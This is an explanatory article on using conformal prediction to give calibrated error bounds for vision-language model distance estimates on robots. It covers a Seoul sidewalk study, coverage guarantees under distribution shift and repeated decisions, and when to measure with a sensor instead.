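Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on measured examples to set the width of its intervals. If new cases are similar enough to the measured ones, the intervals contain the true value at least as often as their nominal level, such as 90% of the time. This holds for any model, however overconfident, but a poor model gets wide intervals. For the sidewalks in Seoul, 90% intervals that did contain 90% of the sidewalk widths were two to three metres wide.

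### The procedure on 19 measured gaps

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. The builder of the robot in the running example could apply it like this:

1. Collect n measured examples that the model did not see in training. These form the calibration set. Here they are photographs of 19 gaps, each with the model's estimate and a tape measurement.
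2. Give each example a score that is higher when the error is worse.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new gap, the interval consists of every width whose score would be at most q.

Only overestimates endanger this robot, so a suitable score is the estimate minus the true width. Suppose the 19 scores, in centimetres, are

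−24, −12, −8, −5, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 21, 34

where negative numbers are underestimates. At the 90% level, k = ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18. The 18th smallest score is 21 cm, so q = 0.21 m. The true width of a new gap should then be at least the estimate minus 0.21 m. For the estimate of 0.80 m, the lower bound is 0.59 m. The robot needs 0.70 m, so it stays out, which is right because the gap is really 0.67 m wide. It would enter only if the model estimated at least 0.91 m.

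A two-sided interval would use the absolute error as the score. The 18th smallest score is then 24 cm, because the largest underestimate also counts. The robot would need an estimate of 0.94 m to enter, and the extra 3 cm would protect it only from gaps wider than estimated.

### Why the coverage is at least 90%

The guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability would hold if the builder photographed 20 gaps, picked one at random as the new case and used the other 19 for calibration.

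Now sort all 20 overestimates. Under exchangeability, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions (assuming no two are equal). The lower bound fails only if the new overestimate is larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19, which puts it in position 19 or 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, so the coverage is 18/20 = 90%. In general,

coverage = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

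The formula contains n + 1 because the new case is ranked together with the n calibration cases. Taking 90% of 19, or about 17, would give a coverage of only 17/20 = 85%. Rounding up can raise the coverage above the nominal level, but by no more than 1/(n + 1).

This argument does not depend on how the model works or on the shape of its error distribution, so the same rule applies to other predictions that robots use. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, uses the distance between the predicted and actual positions of moving obstacles as the score. The k-th smallest score is the radius of the region around each predicted position that should contain the obstacle.

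### Errors that grow with distance

A fixed margin of 0.21 m makes sense if the errors are about the same size everywhere. But errors of scale grow in proportion to distance, as the first section explained, so this margin would be too wide for near objects and too narrow for distant ones.

A ratio score solves this by dividing each estimated distance by the true one. The builder sorts these ratios and takes the k-th smallest as q, so the true distance should be at least the estimate divided by q. For example, a calibration set with distances of 1 to 6 m might give a q of 0.90 m when the score is the overestimate in meters and 1.25 when it is the ratio.

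| Estimated distance | Lower bound, fixed margin of 0.90 m | Lower bound, ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.30 m | 0.96 m |
| 3.0 m | 2.10 m | 2.40 m |
| 6.0 m | 5.10 m | 4.80 m |

Both versions have at least 90% coverage across all distances combined. With the fixed margin, most misses would be on distant objects, and the robot would barely be able to approach anything nearby.

Sorting by the ratio gives the same order as sorting by the overestimate divided by the estimate. According to *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), the guarantee still holds if the overestimate is divided by any positive number that depends only on the model's output for that input. Instead of the estimate, the builder could use a standard deviation from the model or the disagreement within an ensemble. If these signals are larger where the errors are larger, the intervals become narrow for easy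 cases and wide for hard ones. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the signals are unrelated to the errors, the intervals are still valid but of little use.

### Starting from repeated answers

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from an interval instead of a single estimate. Suppose that a model has produced an interval from L to U. The score for a true value y is

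s = max(L − y, y − U)

The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, or a negative number if it falls inside. For an interval from 0.74 to 0.86 m, the scores would be as follows.

| True width | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 m | +0.07 m | 7 cm below the interval |
| 0.80 m | −0.06 m | Inside, 6 cm from the nearer end |
| 0.90 m | +0.04 m | 4 cm above the interval |

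The builder again takes the k-th smallest score, q, and moves both ends of each interval outwards by q. If the original intervals are too wide, q is negative and the intervals shrink.

Romano and colleagues trained networks to predict the lower and upper ends of the interval directly. On 11 public datasets, the corrected 90% intervals had an average length of 1.40, in units of each dataset's typical value, compared with 2.16 for intervals with a fixed margin and 1.81 for intervals from scores divided by a predicted error. All three methods covered about 90% of the true values.

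A vision-language model has no such trained endpoints, so Lieu and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of its 30 answers. Epstein and colleagues had applied the same correction to intervals that language models stated for estimation questions, and it brought the intervals' coverage close to the nominal level.

The method also works for a model whose repeated answers never vary, as with Claude Opus 4.6 in Seoul. L then equals U, so the score is the size of the error, and the interval is valid and has the same margin for every image.

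Using one correction for both ends makes the interval wider than necessary if the model is biased. The models in Seoul overestimated widths, so the lower end had to move down a long way, and a shared correction moves the upper end up by the same amount. The builder can instead calibrate the two ends separately, using L − y as the score for the lower end and y − U for the upper end. The permitted miss rate α is split between them in advance, for example 5% each, and the total miss rate is then at most the sum of the two.

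Correcting each end separately also lets the robot's builder limit the dangerous error, a true width below the interval. With a single correction, Gemini 3 Flash's intervals in Seoul missed the true width in about 9.4% of cases, with the true width below the interval in 9.0% and above it in only 0.4%. A robot that used the lower end as the width would have overestimated the width almost twice as often as if the misses had been split evenly. The robot at the gap needs only the lower end, so its builder could assign the whole 10% miss rate to that end or, better, choose a much smaller rate.

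### The sidewalks of Seoul after calibration

Lieu and colleagues split their 514 photographs at random into 257 for calibration and 257 for testing, and averaged the results over 200 such splits. The table gives the results for 90% intervals for sidewalk width.

| Model | Coverage, separate corrections | Average width, one correction | Average width, separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 2.13 m | 2.01 m |
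| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 2.87 m | 2.27 m |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.5% | 3.71 m | 2.75 m |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.9% | 4.59 m | 3.07 m |

Calibration raised coverage from below 50% to close to 90% for every model, as the theory predicts. Coverage was slightly above 90% because the models tended to answer in steps of 0.1 m, which produced many equal scores. Separate corrections shortened the intervals by 6% for GPT-5.2 and by 33% for InternVL3.5-8B, which had the largest bias. These intervals extend about 1.0 m on either side of their centre for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 m for InternVL3.5-8B.

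If the 514 measured widths followed a normal distribution, an interval based only on their average and spread, ignoring the photograph, would be about 4.5 m wide. GPT-5.2's intervals are less than half as wide, so the model extracts useful information from the photograph. With a single correction for both ends, InternVL3.5-8B's intervals are no better than ignoring the photograph.

For one test image, GPT-5.2 most often answered "2.0 m". The 5th and 95th percentiles of its 30 answers were about 1.55 and 2.44 m. Calibration moved the lower end down by 0.80 m and the upper end up by 0.33 m, so the final interval ran from 0.75 to 2.77 m.

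Korean rules require a clear width of 2.0 m, or 1.5 m where space is short. An inspector can decide whether a sidewalk complies only if the whole interval lies on one side of the limit, and the interval from 0.75 to 2.77 m contains both limits. With the same corrections, an inspector could confirm a width of at least 2.0 m from GPT-5.2's answers only if their 5th percentile was at least 2.80 m, and a width below 1.5 m only if their 95th percentile was at most 1.17 m. Calibrated intervals can therefore identify very wide and very narrow sidewalks, but an inspector would still have to measure those near the limits.

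These corrections would be too large to be practical for the robot. It needs 0.70 m, so the 5th percentile of the model's answers would have to be at least 1.50 m, more than twice that. Errors for gaps between furniture may well be smaller in metres than errors for sidewalks, but the builder would have to measure gaps to find out.

The results were worse for slopes. For the slope along the sidewalk, the 90% intervals were 7.1° to 9.4° wide and the general limit is 3.18°, so only very steep sections could be told apart from acceptable ones. For the slope across the sidewalk, the intervals were 8.2° to 10.0° wide and the general limit is 1.15°, so no image could be classified as within or over the limit. By the same normal approximation, an interval computed without the photographs would be about 8.0° wide, slightly narrower than any of the models' intervals. Separate corrections made little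 difference because the slope errors were not strongly one-sided.

### When every grade is possible

The models also graded the condition of the pavement from A (very good) to E (very poor). For this task, conformal prediction gives a set of possible grades rather than an interval. The score for the true grade is the share of the 30 answers that gave some other grade. If a model answers B 27 times and A 3 times, and the true grade is A, the score is 0.9. The set for a new image contains every grade whose score is at most q.

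If the true grade never appears among the 30 answers, the score is 1, the highest possible. This happened for 70% of the images with GPT-5.2, 81% with InternVL3.5-8B, and 83% with Qwen3-VL-8B. For example, GPT-5.2 usually answered B for 383 of the 412 sidewalks with grade A. When more than about 10% of the calibration scores equal 1, the 90% rule sets q to 1, and every grade passes, including grades that the model never gave. The sets for these three models therefore always contained all five grades, which gave 100% coverage but did not narrow down the grade.

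Gemini 3 Flash missed the true grade entirely in 9.5% of images, just below the limit. About half of the random splits still produced sets with all five grades. At the 85% level, its sets contained 1.8 grades on average and covered 88% of the true grades. These sets gave a definite answer on whether a sidewalk needed maintenance in nearly every case, and wrongly cleared about 1%. However, only 6 of the 514 sidewalks needed maintenance, so always answering "A to C" would have been right 98.8% of the time, and the study cannot show whether the model would notice damaged pavement.

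A more sophisticated score might not help much with such errors. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) gets smaller sets by giving less weight to a candidate answer if its score varies between prompts or versions of the model. This advantage disappears when the scores do not vary, so the method offers little protection against a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

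Still, the sets with all five grades were useful. Before anyone had relied on the models, the calibration set showed that three of them could not grade pavement. Agreement between the answers would have suggested that they could.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over all cases, not for each gap or each type of gap. Suppose 90% of the chairs in a house have ordinary backs and 10% have low backs. A robot's intervals would have 90% coverage if they always contained the true gap width beside ordinary chairs and never contained it beside low-backed ones. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without further assumptions.

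A builder can get a guarantee for each of a few groups, such as low-backed chairs, by calibrating on each group separately. Each group then needs its own measured examples, and the robot has to recognise which group a new chair belongs to.

For safety, the guarantee matters most in dangerous cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrates a warning system only on situations that turned out to be unsafe, so its guarantee applies to those situations and not to all situations on average. To apply this to the robot, the builder would measure 19 gaps narrower than 0.70 m, record the model's estimates and let the robot enter a gap only if the gap's estimate is above the 18th smallest of those 19. By the rank argument, the robot would then enter at most 10% of the gaps that are too narrow. Under an ordinary 90% bound for all gaps,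 it could enter every gap that is too narrow if such gaps made up no more than 10% of the total. The method does not limit how often the robot turns away from gaps that are wide enough, which depends on the model's accuracy.

Luo and colleagues tested this approach on a driver warning system and a grasping robot. The share of missed dangers stayed within the guaranteed limit, and in many of the setups fewer than 1% of safe situations caused a false alarm. They also discuss who can rely on such a guarantee. Clustered failures matter little to a single driver, who will rarely be in more than one near-collision, but a company with a large fleet has to worry about many failures at once. A household robot is more like the fleet, because it may pass the same low-backed chair ten times a day.

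The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A builder has only one, and if its gaps are unusually small, the intervals will be too narrow. Across calibration sets, the true coverage follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters n + 1 − m and m, where m is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a nominal level of 90%, this distribution gives the following ranges.

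| Measured examples | Range of true coverage for 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 19 | 77% to 98% |
| 257 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

With 19 gaps, about one calibration set in 12 would give true coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 examples enough for most purposes, though they have coverage levels such as 90% in mind.

### How many measured examples a low miss rate needs

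The 19 gaps can also give a 95% bound. In that case k = 19, so the margin is the largest overestimate in the set, 34 cm. For a 99% bound, k = ⌈20 × 0.99⌉ = 20, but there is no 20th score, and the method returns an infinitely wide interval. To get a finite interval, k must be no larger than n, which means

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1

The last column of the table is based on the pace of the study in Seoul, which produced 514 measured photographs in about 11 hours of fieldwork.

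| Permitted miss rate | Smallest calibration set | Fieldwork at the pace in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 12 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 2,100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 21,400 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person more than ten years full-time. Querying the model would be easier, since 30 answers per image from GPT-5.2 cost about $0.03, or $30,000 for a million images. Even with a million images, the margin would be the largest error in the set, so one absurd answer could make the robot keep several metres away from everything.

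Meeting the industrial limit from the earlier example, about 3 misses in 10 million critical decisions, would take some 3.6 million measured examples. All of them would have to show a person close to the robot, because a guarantee that holds on average across all situations could still fail when a person is close.

Plans with several steps need still more data. The guarantee in *Safe-Ballbot* applies to each time step separately. To cover a whole plan of N steps, the planner must calibrate each step at a miss rate of α/N. For ten steps and 90% coverage overall, each step needs a 99% interval, and the minimum number of recorded examples rises from 9 to 99.

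Statisticians can reach lower miss rates with fewer examples if they make an assumption about the largest errors. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the tails of most distributions, to the highest 5% of the calibration scores and extends it beyond the largest one. The method uses a cautious upper limit for the margin to allow for errors in the fit. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the most cautious version reached its nominal coverage in almost every test, even at a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, where the standard method mostly gave infinite intervals.

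They also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At the 99.99% level, the standard method again gave infinite intervals, while their intervals were finite and met the target.

Extending a curve fitted to the measured errors is probably the most promising way to reach low miss rates without millions of measurements, but the result depends on the assumed curve. With 1,000 measured gaps, the builder would fit the curve to 50 errors and extend it several thousandfold to reach the industrial limit. A vision-language model's rarest and largest errors may also have a different cause from its ordinary ones. If it usually misjudges a chair's height by a few centimetres but once in 100,000 images measures the distance to the wrong chair, the ordinary errors can't be used to predict how large the rare one will be.

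## Does the conformal guarantee hold on a moving robot?

The basic conformal guarantee usually does not hold on a moving robot. It requires exchangeability, so the distances a robot encounters must be like the measured distances in its calibration set. A robot breaks this condition when it enters a new building, sees the same chair in frame after frame, or chooses its own route. Researchers have found ways to restore a guarantee, but these methods require wider intervals or more data, or provide a weaker guarantee.

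### New buildings and new cameras

Suppose a builder has calibrated distance estimates with the ratio score from the previous section, so that the true distance is at least the estimate divided by 1.25 in 90% of cases. The builder then fits a wider lens, which shortens the focal length from 1,000 to 800 pixels and makes every object look 20% smaller in the image. A model that still assumes the old lens will give distance estimates 25% higher than before, which uses up the whole margin. The bound now holds only where the model would not have overestimated with the old lens, which is about half the time if it used to overestimate and underestimate equally often. Gap widths would be less affected, because the focal length cancels out of them.

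*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) measured how new buildings affect models that follow spoken-style directions through 3D scans of real interiors. At each step the model chooses the next viewpoint from a short list, and conformal prediction turns this choice into a set of plausible moves. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which every set contained the right move stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its target. On routes from unfamiliar buildings, that share stayed above the target for only one of six combinations of model and dataset.

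### Frames that resemble each other

A camera running at 25 frames a second records 1,000 frames of a gap in 40 seconds. These frames provide much less information for calibration than 1,000 independent measured examples, because a model that misjudges the distance to a chair in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, faced this problem when they predicted a person's movements from the last 50 camera frames. Consecutive predictions share 49 of those frames. They therefore divide the number of test cases by

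L = 1 + 2 · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

where ρ₁ is the correlation between misses one frame apart, ρ₂ between misses two frames apart, and so on. (They also halve the number because their dataset contains each recording twice, slightly offset.) If ρ₁ is 0.9 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, L is 19, and 1,000 frames are worth about 53 independent ones. That is too few for a 99% interval, which needs at least 99.

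A random split of the data can hide this problem. Lieu and colleagues split their Seoul photographs this way, so similar stretches of sidewalk could end up in both halves. Their results are good evidence of calibrated coverage at the four sites they photographed, but weaker evidence that it would hold at a new site.

### The robot's own actions

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes how a safety margin can invalidate the data used to set it, because the margin changes how the robot drives. A builder records the errors a robot's obstacle detector makes from the places the robot visits, then sets a margin from those errors. With the margin in place, the robot takes other routes and sees the furniture from other angles, where the detector may do worse.

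People add another feedback loop because they react to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that recordings of pedestrians in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with recordings of pedestrians in front of an accelerating one. New recordings would change the margin and therefore the car's plan, which would change the pedestrians' behaviour again.

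### A silent model update

The provider of a commercial model may change it without telling the robot's builder. Suppose an update adds 10 cm to every width estimate. The 19 measured gaps in the previous section gave a margin of 21 cm, which was enough for 18 of them. After the update, the same margin would be enough for only 14.

No formula can correct for a change in the model that nobody has noticed, but the builder can check for one by keeping the measured photographs and running the model on them every morning. At GPT-5.2's price in the Seoul study, this would cost less than a dollar a day. If the errors have changed, the old margin is no longer valid and the builder needs to calculate a new one.

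### Ten intervals in a row

Even if every condition holds, the guarantee covers one interval at a time, and a robot needs many. If ten 90% intervals miss independently of one another, the chance that all ten hold is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two drives in three include at least one miss. Dependence can help here. If the robot passes the same chair ten times and makes the same error each time, all ten intervals hold together in 90% of homes, but in the other homes the robot is wrong every time.

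The same multiplication applies to the parts of a robot's body. *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Kwon, Michaux and colleagues, 2024) calibrates the predicted sphere of space that each joint of a moving arm takes up, but not what the robot sees. The guarantee for the whole arm is the guarantee for one sphere raised to the power of the number of joints plus one. With seven joints, 99% per sphere becomes 92% for the arm.

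### Choosing the widest-looking gap

A planner that picks the best-looking option tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose every gap in a room is slightly too narrow for the robot, and its width estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 cm. A 90% lower bound is then the estimate minus 19 cm. The robot goes to the gap that looks widest and enters if the lower bound is at least 0.70 m.

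| Gaps in the room | Average overestimate of the widest-looking gap | Chance that the robot enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 10% |
| 2 | 8 cm | 19% |
| 5 | 17 cm | 41% |
| 10 | 23 cm | 65% |

Each gap's bound, taken alone, holds 90% of the time. But when the robot picks the widest-looking of five gaps, it tends to pick the one whose bound is most likely to be wrong. This effect is weaker when the real widths differ a lot, since a doorway will look wider than a crack despite estimation errors. To compensate with five gaps, the builder could calibrate each bound at 98%, which widens the margin from 19 to 31 cm.

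### One score for a whole drive

The most common fix for repetition is to calibrate on whole drives. The builder records 19 drives, takes the largest overestimate in each, and uses the 18th smallest of these as the margin. That margin is then large enough at every step in at least 90% of new drives. Errors within a drive may depend on each other in any way, because only the drives must be exchangeable. However, each drive provides only one number, its worst error. With ten independent gaps per drive and errors as in the table above, the margin would rise from 19 to about 35 cm.

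*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applied conformal prediction to planning with language models in a system called KnowNo. A language model lists possible next steps, such as putting the plastic or the metal bowl in the microwave, and gives each a probability. Calibration on 400 examples sets a threshold, and the robot asks a person for help whenever more than one step passes it. For tasks with several steps, calibration uses the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step.

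In 50 trials, a real arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%. The plan was right in 76% of trials and the task succeeded in 74%, but the robot asked for help in 92%. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the task succeeded only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of step and not its execution, so task success can fall below the target. Ren and colleagues leave uncertainty in perception to future work, so the guarantee would not cover a wrong distance either.

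Feliren and colleagues compared calibration on single steps with calibration on whole routes. With a 90% target, calibrating DUET, one of their four navigation models, on single steps gave sets that contained the right move 85.4% of the time and averaged 2.6 moves. Using one score per route raised coverage to 96.5%, even in unfamiliar buildings, but the sets grew to an average of 6.7 moves, so the robot still has to work out where to go.

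Dixit and colleagues use one score per room. Their detector finds obstacles with a depth sensor and draws a 3D box around each. The score for a room is the amount by which the boxes must grow to enclose every real obstacle from every viewpoint in a fixed sample. Since the score includes the worst viewpoint, the guarantee holds whichever route the robot chooses.

The method was calibrated on about 400 rooms and tested on 100 new simulated rooms with one to five chairs. It kept the rate of missed obstacles below every limit set for it, whereas a version that averaged over viewpoints exceeded every limit. The method was also tested on a real four-legged robot, in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still, in rooms like those used for calibration.

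One score per room also lets the robot combine views. Each new view gives new enlarged boxes, and the robot treats as occupied only the space that lies inside the boxes from every view so far, so the large initial margins shrink quickly as it drives. This would be a mistake with ordinary 90% intervals, because the overlap of ten independent intervals contains the true value only about 35% of the time.

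Where people react to the robot, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate after each change of plan and add a margin for the largest effect the change could have on a pedestrian's path. This requires a known limit on how strongly people react, which is hard to establish for a toddler. They tested the method in simulations of a car and a quadcopter. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeats calibration and planning until both converge, and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods in simulations with two and three agents.

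### Reweighting for a known change

If the builder knows how the new home differs from the calibration homes, they can give more weight to measured examples that resemble the new home. Feliren and colleagues note that this requires knowing how common each kind of case is in the new home relative to the calibration homes.

Suppose low-backed chairs make up 10% of chairs in the calibration homes and 50% in the new one, and that the two largest overestimates among the 19 gaps, 21 and 34 cm, both came from low-backed chairs. Each low-backed example gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each ordinary one gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The new chair is weighted the same way and treated as having an infinitely large gap. The builder adds up the weights from the smallest gap to the largest until they reach 90% of the total.

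For a new ordinary chair, the margin that reaches 90% is 34 cm instead of 21 cm. For a new low-backed chair, its own statistical weight is 20% of the total, so no finite margin reaches 90%. With the same mix of chairs, the builder would have to measure at least 45 gaps to get a finite margin. Reweighting cannot make up for examples the builder never collected, and it fails if the robot cannot recognise a low-backed chair.

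*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) instead uses a generative model to produce the missing calibration examples. The method needs a measurable cause of the change, such as traffic density. It generates synthetic data for the density the vehicle observes and adds a margin to allow for differences between synthetic and real data. Applying it to chairs would first require showing that a vision-language model makes similar errors on synthetic and real images.

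### Adjusting the level after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction keeps changing the interval's width while the robot works. After each case, the software finds out whether the interval contained the true value and updates the permitted miss rate:

α_next = α_now + γ · (α − err)

Here α is the target miss rate, err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the current rate from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is set at 94.5%. Each hit raises the rate by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss. After three misses in a row, the rate is below zero, the interval becomes infinite, and a cautious robot has to stop.

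The rule needs no exchangeability. Over T cases, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T · γ)

where α₁ is the starting rate. With the values above this is 19 / T, which is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases but a useless 19 points after 100.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so like the basic guarantee, it allows a robot to misjudge every low-backed chair. Suppose every tenth gap is beside one. The rule widens the interval after each miss, but the nine ordinary gaps that follow narrow it back to its earlier width, so the robot can misjudge the next low-backed chair too. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object to time-averaged guarantees in general and want a guarantee for each episode.

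*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test with a vision-language model. It uses the same two settings to calibrate the labels on a robot's map. A label determines how much room the robot leaves, with more for a person than for a sofa. Each part of the map gets every label that passes the threshold, and the robot keeps the largest distance that any of them requires. A slower, stronger model supplies the correct labels a little later, and the software then updates the threshold.

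In 2,195 simulated searches, the robot using prediction sets came too close to an object in 9.8% of runs, compared with 13.1% when it used only the most likely label and 25.5% when it ignored labels. It found its targets in 13.8% of runs, compared with 18.4% when it used only the most likely label. Delaying feedback by up to 100 steps made little difference. In 30 trials on a real four-legged robot, the sets contained the right label 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%. The robot succeeded in 14 trials and came too close in five.

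The guarantee starts only once the system has met a kind of object, and it depends on the stronger model being right.

### Recalibrating against a sensor

For distances, the feedback could come from a ranging sensor. The robot estimates a gap from across the room, drives up to it, measures it, and uses the difference to update the margin. If the robot measures only the gaps it chooses to enter, the errors it records will already reflect that selection. However, it will never learn which of the gaps it rejected were usable, so its margin may stay wider than necessary. The robot must also measure each gap before committing to enter it, or the first evidence of an overestimate will be a collision. No published study seems to have tried this with a vision-language model's distance estimates.

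### What robot studies have calibrated

| Study | What it calibrated | One score for each | Source of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Choice of action | Task | None; text lists the objects |
| Dixit and colleagues | Extent of obstacles, in metres | Room | Depth sensor |
| Thumm and colleagues | Pose: a person's joint positions | Joint and moment | Two cameras, or a depth camera |
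| Feliren and colleagues | Choice of action | Route | None; fixed viewpoints |
| Wang and colleagues | Map label | Moment, for the robot's surroundings | Depth map |
| CPNav | Choice of action | Search | Depth camera |
| Policy steering | Choice of action | Task | None; predicted outcomes in words |
| Learnable margin | Clearance, in metres | Waypoint | Simulated sensing |

*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to a vision-language model steering a robot through a home. GPT-5 nano scores possible moves towards an object such as a bed, and the robot discards moves that score below a threshold. Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 500 simulated searches, using the lowest score along the best route in each. In simulated homes, the robot found the object in 86.0% of 200 searches, compared with 81.0% without calibration. A real robot succeeded in 20 of 24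 trials with calibration and 16 of 24 without, a difference that could be chance.

The real robot's threshold came from simulation, so its guarantee assumes that the simulated homes match the real flats. Changing the simulated camera's field of view from 131° to 69° cut success from 86% to 40%. The study does not report coverage for the narrower view, so the drop could come from a broken guarantee or from the camera seeing less. The real robot's threshold also had a modest target of keeping the right route in 55% of searches.

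*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) calibrates a vision-language model that checks a robot arm's planned movements. The arm's software proposes several movements, another model predicts their outcomes, and the vision-language model chooses among descriptions of them or rejects them all. If several pass the threshold, the robot asks a question. In a task with a cup and two bins, calibration raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points. The calibration set had only 80 cases, so with a target of 85% the true coverage could easily lie anywhere from 78% to 91%. Yuan and colleagues calibrated again after retraining the arm's software, as any builder should after a model update.

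*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2025) calibrates distances in metres, but without a vision-language model. A small network sets the clearance at each point of a planned path. In 1,250 simulated trials with undetected glass and hidden obstacles, 91.5% of paths succeeded, compared with 87.8% for a fixed conformal margin, and the paths were shorter. But the calibration pools individual waypoints, so it does not guarantee that the whole path is safe.

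Thumm and colleagues come closest to an industrial safety requirement. They predict the positions of 13 joints at 10 future moments and surround each with a sphere meant to contain the true position 99.99% of the time. On a person who was not in the calibration data, the spheres missed 1.6 times in 10,000, slightly more than the intended 1. Each prediction has 130 spheres, and at least one of them missed in 1.3% of predictions.

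A failed prediction is dangerous only if the robot then touches the person. To estimate how often that happens, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, and four led to undetected contact. They multiplied the probability of a failed prediction by the probability that it leads to contact, and then by 900,000 safety checks an hour. This gave at most 9.5 dangerous failures in ten million hours, just under the limit for performance level d. Without conformal calibration, the figure was about 17,000 times higher. Estimating the two probabilities separately let them avoid collecting millions of measured close encounters.

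However, the bound depends on the simulated positions and on the assumption that misses are no more common near the robot than elsewhere, even though the arm may hide part of the person there. Thumm and colleagues also state that the result is necessary but not sufficient for level d, because their system has no backup if a component fails.

No published study seems to have calibrated a vision-language model's distance estimates and then let a robot act on them. Lieu and colleagues calibrated such estimates but had no robot, and the robot studies that use vision-language models calibrate labels or actions and get distances from other sources. The design by Dixit and colleagues would suit a first experiment. A robot builder would measure every gap in, say, 100 homes, photograph each gap from many positions, and keep the model's largest overestimate in each home. If the errors were similar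 to those on the sidewalks in Seoul, the resulting margin could easily exceed a metre, and the robot would enter hardly any gap between a chair and a wall.

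## When should the robot measure with a sensor instead?

A robot should measure a distance with a ranging sensor whenever a mistake would be serious and the sensor can detect the surface. If the sensor is already running, a reading takes almost no extra time or energy, while a vision-language model's calibrated intervals are usually too wide to tell whether the robot will fit through a gap. The decision is harder when the robot has to stop or turn to take a measurement, or when the sensor misses the surface, as it can with glass.

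### Three ways to combine the model and the sensor

| Design | The model | The sensor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Estimates the distance | Measures only when a trigger fires | Wrong estimates that set off no trigger |
| Sensor first | Names the object and helps to find it in the image | Measures every distance | Readings from the wrong object, or from a surface the sensor misses |
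| Fusion | Estimates, with an uncertainty | Measures, with an uncertainty | An overconfident estimate distorts the result |

The fallback fails if it relies on the model's own confidence to trigger a measurement. A rule such as "measure if the answers vary by more than 10 cm" will not catch an error that the model repeats consistently. In the running example, the model would keep answering about 0.80 m for the 0.67 m gap, and the robot, which needs 0.70 m, would enter without measuring.

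*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel et al., 2026) uses this kind of trigger for yes-or-no questions. Before and after each action, the robot asks a vision-language model the same question in several wordings, such as whether the cup is on the table. If the answers conflict, or the model judges the view insufficient, the robot moves and asks again. In 100 real trials it completed 88% of its tasks, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems, though those also differed in other ways. A mistake could still pass both checks if the model repeats it for every wording. When the robot reaches its viewpoint limit, it accepts the majority answer. At a gap, it should go around instead.

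Fusion weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

width = (m/s_m² + r/s_r²) / (1/s_m² + 1/s_r²)

Here m and s_m are the model's estimate and reported standard deviation, and r and s_r are the sensor's. If the model estimates 0.80 m and the sensor correctly measures 0.67 m with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, the result depends on s_m.

| Model's reported standard deviation | Fused width | Calculated chance that the gap is too narrow |
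|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.67 m | 93% |
| 0.05 m | 0.69 m | 74% |
| 0.02 m | 0.735 m | 0.7% |

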